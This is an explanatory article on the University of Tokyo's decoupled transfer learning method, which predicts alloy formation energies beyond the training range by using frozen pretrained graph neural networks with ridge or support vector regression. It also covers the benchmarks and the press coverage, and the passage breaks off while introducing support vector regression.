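# The University of Tokyo method for predicting properties of materials outside the training data

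## What did the University of Tokyo researchers report?

Decoupled transfer learning is a machine-learning method for predicting the properties of materials outside the range of a model's training data. Tasuku Sugiura and Teruyasu Mizoguchi, of the University of Tokyo's Institute of Industrial Science, published it in 2026. They take graph neural networks (GNNs, which treat a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours) already trained on a large dataset for another task, and use them unchanged to turn each crystal into a list of numbers describing its structure. They then train a much simpler regression model to predict the property of interest from those numbers.

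For their main result, Sugiura and Mizoguchi trained their model on alloys in the 2018 release of a public database, then used it to predict the formation energy of alloys that appeared only in the 2021 release. Formation energy is roughly the energy that elements gain or lose by combining. Some of the later alloys had higher formation energies than any in the training data. On those alloys, the model's typical error was 0.881 electronvolts per atom. That is 68% lower than the error of 2.778 from a GNN that the researchers fine-tuned in the usual way, by training the whole network further on the alloy data.

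That percentage covers only the alloys beyond the training range, and it is relative to CGCNN (crystal graph convolutional neural network), a 2018 network. The best earlier method on the same data was more accurate than CGCNN. Its error over all the test alloys, inside and outside the training range, was 0.537 electronvolts per atom, and the new method's was 0.296, a reduction of 45%. An error of 0.881 is also still large, at about a third of the spread of formation energies in the training data, so the predictions for the most extreme alloys were much better than CGCNN's but still not accurate.

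### Publication

Sugiura and Mizoguchi posted a preprint on 20 February 2026. The journal version appeared in *PRX Intelligence*, volume 1, article 023019 (doi 10.1103/pbrg-x848). The science writer Wanjek (2026) dates the journal publication to 24 November in *Teaching AI to Venture into Uncharted Chemical Territory*. A story published the same day by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, *Un enfoque robusto permite a la IA extrapolar a materiales no descubiertos* (2026), says only that the findings came out "recently". The preprint and both news accounts of the journal article give the same 68% figure.

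The American Physical Society launched the journal on 19 November 2025 to cover machine learning and AI in scientific research (Boatman, 2026, *Q&A with Anatole von Lilienfeld*). It was to start accepting submissions in February 2026, the month of the preprint (Dellamonica, 2025, *Von Lilienfeld to edit new journal, PRX Intelligence*).

Mizoguchi's group at the institute is the Nano Materials Design Laboratory. The lab says it aims to understand how a material's atomic and electronic structure gives rise to its functions, so that researchers can design materials instead of finding them by chance. A green-technology programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency funded the present work.

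### Crystals and formation energy

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three dimensions. To specify one, a researcher describes its smallest repeating box, called the unit cell, by giving the lengths of its edges, the angles between them, and the type and position of each atom inside it. The arrangement can matter as much as the elements. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but diamond is hard and transparent because its atoms bond in a three-dimensional network, while graphite is soft and black because its atoms bond in flat sheets. Sugiura and Mizoguchi start from the full structure because a model given only the chemical formula could not distinguish diamond from graphite.

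The researchers mostly predict formation energy, which is the energy of a compound relative to its pure elements, divided by the number of atoms. Suppose an invented compound AB has one atom of each element and an energy of −10 electronvolts (eV), while an atom of A in pure solid A has −3 eV and an atom of B in pure solid B has −5 eV. The separate atoms total −8 eV, so combining them lowers the energy by 2 eV, which gives a formation energy of −1 eV per atom. The negative sign means that the compound has a lower energy than the separate elements. If the compound's energy were −7 eV, its formation energy would be +0.5 eV per atom, and the separate elements would have the lower energy.

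One eV per atom is about 96 kilojoules per mole of atoms, or about forty times the typical thermal energy of an atom at room temperature. The alloys in the 2018 training data ranged from −1.090 to 1.575 eV per atom, while the 2021 alloys reached 4.416. The 68% therefore comes from alloys at the very unfavourable end of the range, which a chemist would normally want to rule out. Even a negative value does not guarantee that a compound is stable, since another compound of the same elements may have lower energy.

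### Where the "true" values come from

Almost all of these energies were calculated with density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for solids, rather than measured in a laboratory. An exact calculation would have to account for how every electron affects every other, which is infeasible for more than a small number of electrons. DFT, which dates from the 1960s, instead uses the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space. In principle, the density determines the lowest energy of the whole system, but physicists have to approximate one unknown term in the energy formula.

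A DFT program guesses the electron density, works out which states the electrons would occupy at that density, computes a new density from those states, and repeats until the density stops changing. Usually it then moves the atoms towards lower energy and repeats the whole process. In standard programs, computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of the unit cell makes the calculation take about eight times as long. A small crystal may take minutes on a good machine, while a large or magnetic one may take days. This is practical for thousands of materials, and Mizoguchi's group had already calculated 9,024 layered compounds this way. It is much less practical for millions of candidates, which makes a trained model attractive because it needs a tiny fraction of the time per material.

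A model trained on values from density functional theory (DFT) can at best reproduce those values. Sugiura and Mizoguchi measure their error of 0.881 eV per atom against DFT values, so it doesn't include DFT's own error relative to the real material.

The alloy values come from the Materials Project, a large, free database made up mostly of DFT results. Its maintainers keep adding materials and publish dated releases, so researchers can train a model on one release and test it on materials added later. Sugiura and Mizoguchi used the same alloys as an earlier study of the problem. They trained on the release of 1 June 2018 and tested on alloys found only in the release of 10 November 2021. Alloys new to the database in 2021 may already have been known to chemists.

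### Training, testing and measuring error

A model learns from a training set of structures with known property values. The researchers hold back a second set of examples, the test set. They give the model only the structures from this set and compare its predictions with the known values. The result is a fair estimate of later performance only if the test materials differ from the training materials about as much as the materials in real use will.

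Three measures of error are standard, and a made-up test on three materials shows how they differ (all values in eV per atom).

| Material | DFT value | Prediction | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Q | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| R | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the errors with their signs ignored, (0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.40. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, √(1.02 / 3) ≈ 0.58. Squaring gives the large error on R nearly all the weight. If the predictions for P and Q became perfect, the MAE would fall to 0.33, but the RMSE would still be about 0.58. The 68% compares two RMSEs, so it mainly reflects large errors.

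R² compares the model's errors with those of a baseline that predicts the average DFT value for every material. Here the average is 0.5, and the squared distances of the three DFT values from it add up to 3.5. The model's squared errors add up to 1.02, so R² = 1 − 1.02 / 3.5 ≈ 0.71. A perfect model scores 1, the baseline scores 0, and a model worse than the baseline scores below zero. For example, a model that predicted −0.5 for all three materials would miss material R by 2.5 and have an R² of about −0.86. Because R² depends on how widely the true values vary, the same errors give a higher R² on a varied test set than on a uniform one, so it is a poor guide for comparing results across datasets.

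### Interpolation and extrapolation

Someone might learn to guess the weight of fruit by eye by practising only on apples and oranges between 100 and 250 grams. Guessing the weight of another 180-gram apple is interpolation, because both the fruit and the weight are familiar. A 180-gram pear is harder because the kind of fruit is new, even though its weight is within the familiar range. A 400-gram orange is a familiar fruit, but it is heavier than any the learner has practised on, and a learner who expects fruit to weigh 100 to 250 grams will probably guess too low. With a watermelon, both the kind of fruit and the weight are new.

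The same cases exist for materials, and Sugiura and Mizoguchi test them separately. Structural extrapolation means predicting properties for kinds of crystal structure absent from the training data. Property extrapolation means predicting values above or below every value in the training data. The researchers call the combination coupled extrapolation and consider it the hardest case and the closest to a real search.

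Layered compounds can illustrate both structural and property extrapolation. They are crystals made of stacked sheets (the host) with other atoms between them, such as lithium between the carbon sheets of graphite in a battery. If the training data contain many layered compounds but none based on graphite, predicting the energy of lithium in graphite is structural extrapolation, as long as the answer falls within the range of the training values. If the training data include the compound's host, but every training compound has a formation energy between −1.7 and 0.1 eV per atom, predicting a compound whose true value is −2.0 is property extrapolation.

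The layered compounds can be sorted this cleanly because the group built each of the 9,024 structures by pairing one of 188 hosts with one of 48 kinds of inserted atom. The alloys are too varied to divide into structural families, so while the alloy test certainly involves property extrapolation at its upper end, it also includes an unknown amount of structural novelty.

### What the press accounts claimed

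Both news accounts correctly report the 68% figure and link it to the extrapolation test. The Europa Press headline goes further, stating (in translation) that a robust approach lets AI extrapolate to undiscovered materials. The test used alloys whose structures and energies were already in a database, and the researchers kept them out of the training data. This is a reasonable way to simulate undiscovered materials, but the work has not produced any new material.

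Wanjek quotes Mizoguchi as saying that "surprisingly, more complexity is not the answer". The three pretrained networks that supply the structural description are complicated, and had already been trained on a very large number of atomic structures. Only the last step, from description to property, is simple. In a fuller comment to Europa Press, Mizoguchi credited the pretrained networks with capturing detailed structural information and the simple regression with extending trends past the training range. On that reading, his claim is that nobody had to build a new, bigger network, which is true of this work but doesn't mean that complexity contributed nothing.

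Europa Press also stresses that the method requires little, since a research group can combine publicly available pretrained networks with standard regression tools and skip large-scale retraining. It lists batteries, catalysts and alloys among the possible uses. These are hopes for now, as the published tests cover formation energy and one electronic property, the Fermi energy, but not the performance of batteries or catalysts. Both accounts mention limits. In Wanjek's, Mizoguchi acknowledges that the predictions are less reliable when the chemical bonding is fundamentally different or when the training data contain too little of an element.

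The word "AI" may mislead readers here more than any of the numbers. Wanjek opens with AI solving mathematical problems and later compares the research with a mathematician's work with the chatbot Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. The Tokyo method is a different sort of program, which takes in a crystal structure and outputs a number without using text or reasoning in words. The same institute has also worked with language models, in a project called MatAgent. The University of Tokyo's *Large Language Models Unleash AI's Potential for Autonomous and Explainable Materials Discovery* explains that MatAgent uses a large language model to steer a search through possible inorganic materials and suggest promising ones. A chemist using decoupled transfer learning has to supply the candidates and gets an estimate for each.

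## Why do models fail on materials unlike those they were trained on?

Many entries in materials databases are near-copies of one another, because researchers often create them by taking one crystal structure and swapping the elements in it. Researchers usually test a model on materials picked at random from the database, which leaves most of the near-copies of those materials in the training set. The model can then score well by predicting roughly the same value for each test material as its near-copies have.

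In the layered compounds from Mizoguchi's group, each host appears with 48 different inserted atoms. If a researcher sets aside a random fifth of the compounds for testing, a typical test compound still has about 38 compounds with the same host in the training set. Even splitting the data by host can leave near-copies of test compounds in the training set, because some hosts are the same substance with its sheets stacked in a different order. Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, therefore merged the hosts into 139 groups by composition and kept each group on one side of the split.

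### The 2018-to-2021 alloy test

The Tokyo researchers took their alloy test from *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction* (2022, published in a journal in 2023). In it, Li, DeCost and colleagues mainly studied ALIGNN (atomistic line graph neural network), a GNN that uses the angles between bonds as well as their lengths.

At the time, ALIGNN led a public ranking for predicting formation energy. Its developers had trained it on 60,000 materials from the 2018 release, and its mean absolute error on random test materials from the same release was 0.022 eV per atom. Li and colleagues then tested it on alloys made only from the first 34 metallic elements, lithium to barium. The 2021 release contained 7,800 of these alloys, and the test set was the 5,539 that were not in the 2018 release.

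ALIGNN's error on the new alloys was 0.297 eV per atom, more than 13 times as large. The model still did reasonably well on alloys with formation energies below 0.5 eV per atom. Above that, it underestimated the formation energies of a large share of alloys by 0.5 to 3.5 eV per atom, and for some it predicted a negative energy when the DFT value was strongly positive.

The researchers also trained three simpler models on 90 numerical features of each material's composition and structure. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. XGBoost adds up the predictions of trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. A linear forest fits ridge regression, a form of linear regression, then fits a random forest to its errors.

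| Model | MAE, random 2018 test | MAE, new alloys | RMSE, new alloys |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN | 0.022 | 0.297 | 0.747 |
| XGBoost | 0.075 | 0.239 | 0.537 |
| Random forest | 0.088 | 0.382 | 0.879 |
| Linear forest | 0.108 | 0.327 | 0.606 |

Measured by error in eV per atom, ALIGNN was more than three times as accurate as XGBoost on the random test but less accurate on the new alloys. Someone who chose between them by random-test score would have picked the worse model for the new alloys.

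Elements that were rare in the training data were not the cause. The 2018 release had few alloys containing potassium, rubidium or caesium, yet ALIGNN's errors on new alloys of those elements were small. The range of energies doesn't explain the failure either. ALIGNN had trained on the whole 2018 database, not only its alloys, and the energies in that database reached 4.389 eV per atom, almost as high as that of the most extreme new alloy. The large errors also began at 0.5 eV per atom, well inside the range of the 2018 alloys.

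The badly predicted alloys had similar structures. Most contained three elements and belonged to a single symmetry class, space group 71. Their lattices were strongly distorted and their atoms had few close neighbours, a combination that was rare among the 2018 alloys. On Li and colleagues' two-dimensional map of the 90 features, most of these alloys formed a cluster away from the training alloys. A rare symmetry class alone wasn't enough to cause poor predictions, since ALIGNN did well on 538 new alloys from a class with only 15 examples among the 2018 alloys. The high-energy alloys in this test mostly differ from the training alloys in both structure and energy, so the test is closer to coupled extrapolation than to a pure test of extreme values.

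Li and colleagues offered two remedies. One is to include a linear component in the model, which can continue a trend beyond the training data. Adding ridge regression to the random forest, to make a "linear forest", cut its RMSE on the new alloys from 0.879 to 0.606. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the features whose values in the test set went far beyond those in the training set. It also depended on the non-alloys in the database. When trained only on the 2018 alloys, both XGBoost and the linear forest were only about as accurate as the random forest.

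The Tokyo method improved on XGBoost even though Sugiura and Mizoguchi trained it only on the 2018 alloys, which gave it far fewer formation energies to learn from.

The other remedy is to add a small amount of well-chosen data. Li and colleagues moved 50 alloys from the island on their map into the random forest's training set, and its MAE on the new alloys fell to 0.13 eV per atom. Adding 50 randomly chosen alloys lowered it only to 0.27, and it took five times as many random alloys to reach the same accuracy. Choosing the alloys on which the three simple models disagreed most worked slightly better than choosing from the island. They tested this remedy only with the random forest because retraining ALIGNN each time would have taken too long. The remedy also requires extra DFT calculations, though 50 alloys is under 1% of the test set.

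### Other tests of unfamiliar materials

Researchers can make a test harder without waiting for a new database release. Meredig and colleagues did this in 2018 by grouping similar materials into clusters and holding out a whole cluster at a time. Omee and colleagues tested GNNs on splits of this kind in 2024. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) reports that the MAE rose to five times its usual level on some of these splits.

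*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 1,375 tests of 12 GNNs. No network was best on every test, and two older ones, SchNet from 2018 and ALIGNN from 2021, remained competitive with networks from 2024 and 2025, so newer architecture alone has not solved the problem. For one family of splits, the researchers set the number of clusters to make the errors as large as possible, so those results reflect bad cases rather than typical ones.

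Many tests that look like extrapolation are much easier than this. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests that removed from the training data every material with a given element, a given row or column of the periodic table, or a given symmetry. ALIGNN still reached an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that removed a single element from the Materials Project data, and in all of the tests that removed a single space group.

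The symmetry tests are easy because crystals in different symmetry classes can be almost identical. Stretching a cubic crystal slightly along one axis moves it into another class but barely moves its atoms, so a training set without cubic crystals still contains near-copies of them. Another test used compounds of five or more elements. Earlier researchers had cited results on such compounds as evidence that a large model could generalise, but 92% of the materials in the test lay in regions that the training data covered well. Li and colleagues concluded that most of their tests measured interpolation.

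However, a model with an R² of 0.95 can still make sizable errors. In the symmetry tests, that score corresponded to an MAE of about 0.15 eV per atom, more than four times ALIGNN's 0.033 on a random split. The models often predicted the held-out groups well, but not always as accurately as materials similar to their training data.

The newest benchmark, from November 2026, had similar results. Yu and colleagues trained four GNNs on five properties and held out groups such as oxides, nitrides or cubic crystals, for 264 combinations in all. The networks had higher error on the held-out group in only 153 combinations, and did at least as well on the supposedly unfamiliar materials in the other 111.

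In the 2024 study, properties of compounds containing hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen were especially hard to predict. With all oxygen compounds removed from one database, 87% of them lay outside the region covered by the remaining data, and ALIGNN's R² on those was close to zero. When Li and colleagues removed hydrogen compounds from a very large database and increased the training set from 10,000 materials to a million, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold. As the network improved on materials without hydrogen, its predictions for hydrogen compounds became systematically too high.

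Zhao and Li (2026), in *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, studied how a GNN handles an element absent from its training data. One common scheme gives each element its own input slot. If no training material contains hydrogen, training never properly sets the weights attached to the hydrogen slot, so they add something close to noise at test time. In five of six cases, this scheme did worse than giving the network no information about the elements. Schemes that describe elements by shared attributes, such as their place in the periodic table, generally did better.

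A few examples helped far more than any of these schemes. Adding just two hydrogen compounds to the training set cut the error on the other hydrogen compounds by more than 75%, and adding two fluorine compounds did the same for fluorine. Ten compounds of each element brought the MAE below 0.2 eV per atom for all six elements tested. In a separate run, using ten hydrogen compounds only to shift and rescale the network's predictions reduced the error from 1.622 to 0.594, while retraining on the same ten reduced it to 0.135, so the network was learning more than a fixed correction.

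Most of these benchmarks test models on kinds of material left out of training, so they show less about how well models predict property values beyond the training range. *Towards Extrapolation in Deep Material Property Regression*, a 2025 conference paper, addresses this with seven tests on extreme values, and existing methods did poorly on them.

### Decision trees outside their data

For decision trees, part of the failure follows directly from the arithmetic. A tree sorts materials by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether the atoms have fewer than eight close neighbours on average. Each material ends up in a group, called a leaf, and the tree predicts the average of the *n* training values in that leaf:

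f(x) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

The tree predicts an average of training values, so it can't predict above the highest or below the lowest. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it has the same limits. A forest trained only on the 2018 alloys couldn't predict more than their maximum of 1.575 eV per atom.

XGBoost adds trees instead of averaging them, so this limit doesn't apply. Suppose a distorted lattice raises a compound's energy by 1 eV and a large atom raises it by another 1 eV. The training set has three compounds: one with neither feature (0 eV), one with only the distortion (1 eV) and one with only the large atom (1 eV).

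1. The first tree asks about distortion. It predicts 1 for distorted compounds and 0.5, the average of 0 and 1, for the rest.
2. The remaining errors are 0 for the distorted compound, −0.5 for the one with neither feature and +0.5 for the one with the large atom.
3. The second tree asks about the large atom. It adds 0.5 if there is one and subtracts 0.25 if there isn't.

For a new compound with both features, the two trees give 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 eV. This is below the correct value of 2 eV but above the training maximum of 1 eV. However, XGBoost can't follow a trend in a single feature indefinitely, because once the feature passes the highest threshold in any of the trees, increasing it further doesn't change the prediction.

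### Neural networks outside their data

A neural network that predicts a number usually ends with a weighted sum, which has no built-in maximum. Its predictions far from the training data depend on the network and on how the new inputs differ from those it was trained on.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or outputs zero if it isn't. The whole network therefore computes a function made of straight pieces, with bends where units switch on or off. Xu and colleagues proved that the function quickly becomes straight outside the training data. Start at the origin, travel a distance t in some direction **v**, and then take a further step h:

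f((t + h)**v**) − f(t**v**) → βh as t grows

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the network's actual slope and β shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

The proof covers two-layer networks with infinitely many units, trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, Xu and colleagues saw the same behaviour begin just outside the training range. A straight line fitted the predictions beyond that range with an R² above 0.99.

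A network that continues in a straight line beyond its training data can still predict values well outside the range it was trained on. Suppose a network learns y = x² from examples with x between 0 and 2, then continues in a straight line with slope 4, the slope of the curve at x = 2. At x = 4 it predicts 4 + 4 × 2 = 12, which is below the correct value of 16 but three times the highest training value of 4.

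A ReLU network can extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues argued that building the non-linear part of a harder problem into the network's structure or inputs brings the problem closer to this case. They trained GNNs to predict how bodies move under gravity. Given only masses, positions and velocities, the networks did badly on unseen masses and distances. They did better when given a precalculated gravitational term for each pair of bodies. This term added no information, but it left the networks with only linear relationships to learn. Xu and colleagues suggested that pretrained networks could also supply such inputs, which is close to the idea behind decoupled transfer learning.

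Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks for images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, for example as the researchers rotated handwritten digits further, the predictions tended to drift towards a constant. That constant was close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. For a network trained to minimise squared error, that guess is the average of the training values.

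Their explanation is that training tunes each layer to the patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In trained networks, these constants produce roughly the best guess a model could make without using the input.

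The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues moved steadily further in one direction, which makes the input larger. Rotating a digit changes its pattern without making it larger. A distorted alloy may be more like the rotated digit, though neither group tested crystals.

### Does end-to-end training lock predictions inside the training range?

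Sugiura and Mizoguchi blame end-to-end training for this failure, because the features and the final prediction adjust together to fit the target property. They write in their introduction that this "locks model outputs within training ranges". In their methods section, they make the weaker claim that deep networks "tend to produce outputs within their training range".

The evidence supports only the weaker claim. Xu and colleagues' theorem applies to networks trained end to end, and the predictions of these networks eventually exceed any limit whenever the slope β isn't zero. GNNs can also predict values outside the training range, though those predictions may be useless. When Tan and colleagues tested SchNet on the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, its average error was in the tens of millions of degrees.

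The drift that Kang and colleagues describe fits the alloy results better, but it is also only a tendency. They found exceptions, including a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its estimates rose as they added speckled noise to the pictures, instead of drifting towards the average, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. They also assumed that the true values would be distributed much as they were in training, which is deliberately not the case in a test of extreme values.

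The size of CGCNN's error in the Tokyo test is also evidence against a simple ceiling. Its RMSE was 2.778 eV per atom on alloys with energies between 1.575 and 4.416. A model limited by such a ceiling would predict 1.575, the highest energy in its training data, for every alloy. Its error would be at most 2.841, and only on the alloy with the highest energy. Unless nearly all of these alloys had energies close to 4.4, CGCNN was predicting values well below 1.575 and would have done better by always predicting 1.575.

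## How does decoupled transfer learning work?

Sugiura and Mizoguchi never train their neural networks on formation energies. Every weight in the pretrained networks stays fixed ("frozen"), and only the regression model learns from the alloys or layered compounds. Each prediction takes five steps:

1. Turn the crystal into a graph of atoms and their neighbours.
2. Run the graph through three pretrained networks, each of which produces a list of numbers (a vector) for every atom.
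3. Average each network's vectors over the atoms, which leaves one vector per network.
4. Join the three vectors end to end and normalise the result, so that all the numbers have a similar scale.
5. Pass the result to the regression model, which outputs the formation energy.

Nickel aluminide (NiAl) is a simple alloy to follow through these steps. Its unit cell is a cube 2.89 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), with nickel at the corners and aluminium in the centre.

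### From crystal to graph

The three pretrained networks come from the Open Catalyst Project. Its founders, Chanussot, Das and colleagues (2020), in *The Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20) Dataset and Community Challenges*, linked each atom to up to 50 neighbours within 6 ångströms. A nickel atom in NiAl therefore has links to 8 aluminium atoms at 2.50 ångströms, 6 nickel atoms at 2.89, 12 nickel atoms at 4.08 and 24 aluminium atoms at 4.79. These links reach the limit of 50, so the graph leaves out 14 slightly more distant atoms that are also within 6 ångströms.

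The graph contains only two atoms, because the unit cell has one nickel and one aluminium atom and the rest of the crystal repeats them. Eight of the nickel atom's links lead to the same aluminium atom at the same distance, and each represents a copy of it in a different cell. This is why Xie and Grossman (2017), in *Crystal Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for an Accurate and Interpretable Prediction*, designed CGCNN to allow several links between the same two atoms.

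### Message passing

At first, each atom's vector describes only its element. The network then updates the vectors in rounds, using information from each atom's neighbours. Klicpera, Groß and Günnemann (2020), in *Directional Message Passing for Molecular Graphs*, give the general form of one round:

new **h**ᵢ = U( **h**ᵢ , Σⱼ M(**h**ⱼ, **e**ᵢⱼ) )

Here **h**ᵢ is the vector of atom i, **h**ⱼ is the vector of a neighbour j, and **e**ᵢⱼ describes the link between them, usually its length. The function M turns each neighbour and link into a "message". The network adds up the messages from all the neighbours, and the function U combines the total with the atom's old vector.

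A made-up version with one number per atom shows how this works. Let nickel start at 10 and aluminium at 3. The message is the neighbour's number divided by the distance, and the update adds a tenth of the total. Counting only the eight nearest neighbours:

- Nickel receives 8 × 3 / 2.50 = 9.6, so its number becomes 10 + 0.96 = 10.96.
- Aluminium receives 8 × 10 / 2.50 = 32, so its number becomes 3 + 3.2 = 6.2.

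If the crystal were stretched so that the neighbours were 2.60 ångströms apart, nickel's number would be 10.92 instead. The number now depends on the structure as well as the element. In a second round, nickel would receive aluminium's new number, which already reflects aluminium's own neighbours, so each round brings in information from further away.

In the real networks, the vectors have a hundred or more numbers, and M and U contain weights learned in pretraining. The Open Catalyst versions use three to six rounds.

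### The three networks

CGCNN begins with properties of each element, such as its group in the periodic table and its electronegativity. The original version sorts each distance between atoms into one of ten bins, so it cannot distinguish two distances in the same bin. Xie and Grossman first used the same weights for every neighbouring atom. They then had the network calculate how much each neighbour should count, which reduced the mean absolute error in formation energy from 0.136 to 0.039 eV per atom on test crystals.

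*SchNet* (Schütt, Sauceda and colleagues, 2017) uses the exact distance, which it represents by its closeness to a series of reference distances 0.1 ångströms apart. A distance of 2.53 ångströms gives the largest value at the 2.5 reference and a slightly smaller one at 2.6. A small network converts these values into a filter, which multiplies the neighbour's vector number by number. A slight change in distance therefore changes the message slightly, with no jump at the edge of a bin.

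SchNet starts with a vector of random numbers for each element and adjusts the numbers during training. After Schütt and colleagues trained the network on crystals from the Materials Project, elements from the same group of the periodic table had similar vectors, although the network had received no information about the groups.

DimeNet++ uses angles as well as distances. Klicpera and colleagues explain the benefit by comparing a ring of six atoms with two separate triangles, all with the same bond length. If the graph links only bonded atoms, every atom in both cases has two neighbours at the same distance, so a network that uses only distances cannot distinguish the ring from the triangles. A network that also uses angles can, because the angles are 120 degrees in a flat hexagon and 60 degrees in a triangle. With a cutoff of 6 ångströms, distances alone would be enough for ordinary bond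 lengths, since each atom in the ring would also be linked to the atoms further round it.

To use angles, DimeNet stores a vector for each link instead of each atom. It updates the vector for the link from atom j to atom i using the links that arrive at j and the angles they make with that link. In the NiAl graph, each of the 100 links would combine with 49 others, making 4,900 angles for a unit cell of two atoms. In *Fast and Uncertainty-Aware Directional Message Passing for Non-Equilibrium Molecules*, Gasteiger, Giri and colleagues (2020) introduced DimeNet++, which replaces the slowest part of this calculation with a simple multiplication and makes several smaller changes. It was eight times as fast as DimeNet and about 10% more accurate on a standard set of small molecules.

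All three networks give the same output if someone rotates the crystal, because rotation changes neither distances nor angles.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi chose the three networks because they expected each to capture richer information than the last: binned distances, exact distances, and distances with angles. However, Chanussot and colleagues had replaced CGCNN's bins with a smooth description like SchNet's, which made CGCNN considerably more accurate. If the Tokyo researchers used that version, as seems likely, CGCNN and SchNet receive much the same information about distances and differ mainly in how they process it.

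### What the networks learned in pretraining

Chanussot and colleagues, mostly at Facebook AI Research and Carnegie Mellon University, built Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20) to speed up the search for catalysts. Each run starts with a small molecule or fragment, such as water, ammonia or carbon monoxide, on a surface cut from a crystal. A DFT program then moves the atoms step by step towards lower energy. The dataset contains 1.28 million runs and about 265 million individual energy calculations, covering 82 molecules and fragments and surfaces made from 55 elements.

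The main quantity in the dataset is the adsorption energy, which measures how strongly the molecule binds to the surface:

E(adsorption) = E(surface with molecule) − E(surface alone) − E(molecule alone)

If the three energies on the right were −105, −90 and −14 eV, the adsorption energy would be −1 eV. Adsorption energy is a different quantity from formation energy, so the pretrained networks can't predict formation energies directly. The regression model has to learn the connection between the two from the new training data.

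The networks can also learn from the force on each atom, which shows how the energy changes as the atom moves. The training set for this task has 134 million structures, many of which are successive steps of the same run. Successive steps show the same atoms in slightly different positions, which helps a network learn how energy depends on distances and angles.

Chanussot and colleagues report the following results for the versions trained on both energies and forces. The errors are mean absolute errors in adsorption energy, in eV per system, not per atom.

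| Network | Length of atom vector | Weights (millions) | Error, familiar molecules and surfaces | Error, new molecules and surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGCNN | 512 | 3.6 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| SchNet | 1,024 | 7.4 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| DimeNet++ | 192 | 1.8 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Always guessing the median | – | – | 2.06 | 2.55 |

The networks had clearly learned something about how atoms interact, though errors of around half an eV are large for choosing a catalyst. The Tokyo method only needs vectors that differ in useful ways between crystals, so the predicted adsorption energies don't have to be accurate.

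Pretraining on surfaces could help with the difficult alloys. An atom at a surface has no neighbours on one side, so OC20 contains many atoms with few close neighbours. Atoms in the alloys that ALIGNN predicted worst in the earlier study also had few close neighbours. Sugiura and Mizoguchi did not test whether this similarity matters.

They do note that the test alloys are not in OC20, so the networks were not pretrained on them. This is true of the complete crystals, but Chanussot and colleagues cut OC20's surfaces from materials in the Materials Project, so OC20 may include surfaces of some of the same alloys. This overlap can't explain the 68% result, because that result is for alloys with formation energies above 1.575 eV per atom, and the OC20 researchers used only materials with formation energies of zero or below.

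Some elements in the Tokyo datasets, including lithium, do not appear in OC20. SchNet's initial numbers for these elements are still essentially random, because pretraining never adjusted them to the element's chemistry. But every lithium atom starts with the same numbers, so the regression model can learn what they mean if its training data contain enough lithium compounds.

### From atoms to one vector per crystal

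Crystals have different numbers of atoms, but a regression model needs a list of fixed length. Sugiura and Mizoguchi therefore average the atom vectors from each network. In the made-up example, NiAl would get (10.96 + 6.2) / 2 = 8.58.

Averaging gives the same answer whichever unit cell the researcher chooses. A cell twice as large would contain two nickel and two aluminium atoms, with the same average. Formation energy per atom doesn't change with the size of the cell either. But averaging loses information. A crystal whose two atoms have the values 2 and 8 gets the same average as one whose atoms both have the value 5.

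The researchers then join the averages from the three networks and normalise them. The preprint doesn't give the length of the final vector or the exact pretrained versions of the networks. If the vector lengths in the table apply, the final vector would contain 512 + 1,024 + 192 = 1,728 numbers, about 59% of them from SchNet. SchNet would then probably have the most influence on which crystals count as similar, because support vector regression compares crystals by the total difference between their vectors.

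### Ridge regression

Sugiura and Mizoguchi tested two regression models. Ridge regression, the simpler one, multiplies each number in the crystal's vector **x** by a weight and adds a constant:

f(**x**) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … = b + **w**·**x**

Training chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors on the training materials plus a penalty on large weights:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(**x**ᵢ))² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …)

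Here yᵢ is the DFT value for material i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With more than a thousand overlapping features, many combinations of weights can fit the training data almost equally well. Some include large positive and negative weights that cancel out on the training materials but may not on new ones. The penalty favours solutions with smaller weights.

A single formula gives the best weights. Let X be a table with one row per training material and one column per feature, and let **y** be the list of DFT values. After subtracting the average from each column of X and from **y**, the solution is

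**w** = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ**y**

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). With a single feature, this reduces to w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ), so a larger λ makes the line less steep.

### Support vector regression

Support vector regression (SVR) predicts from a new material's similarity to the training materials. The main results use SVR with a Gaussian kernel, also called a radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

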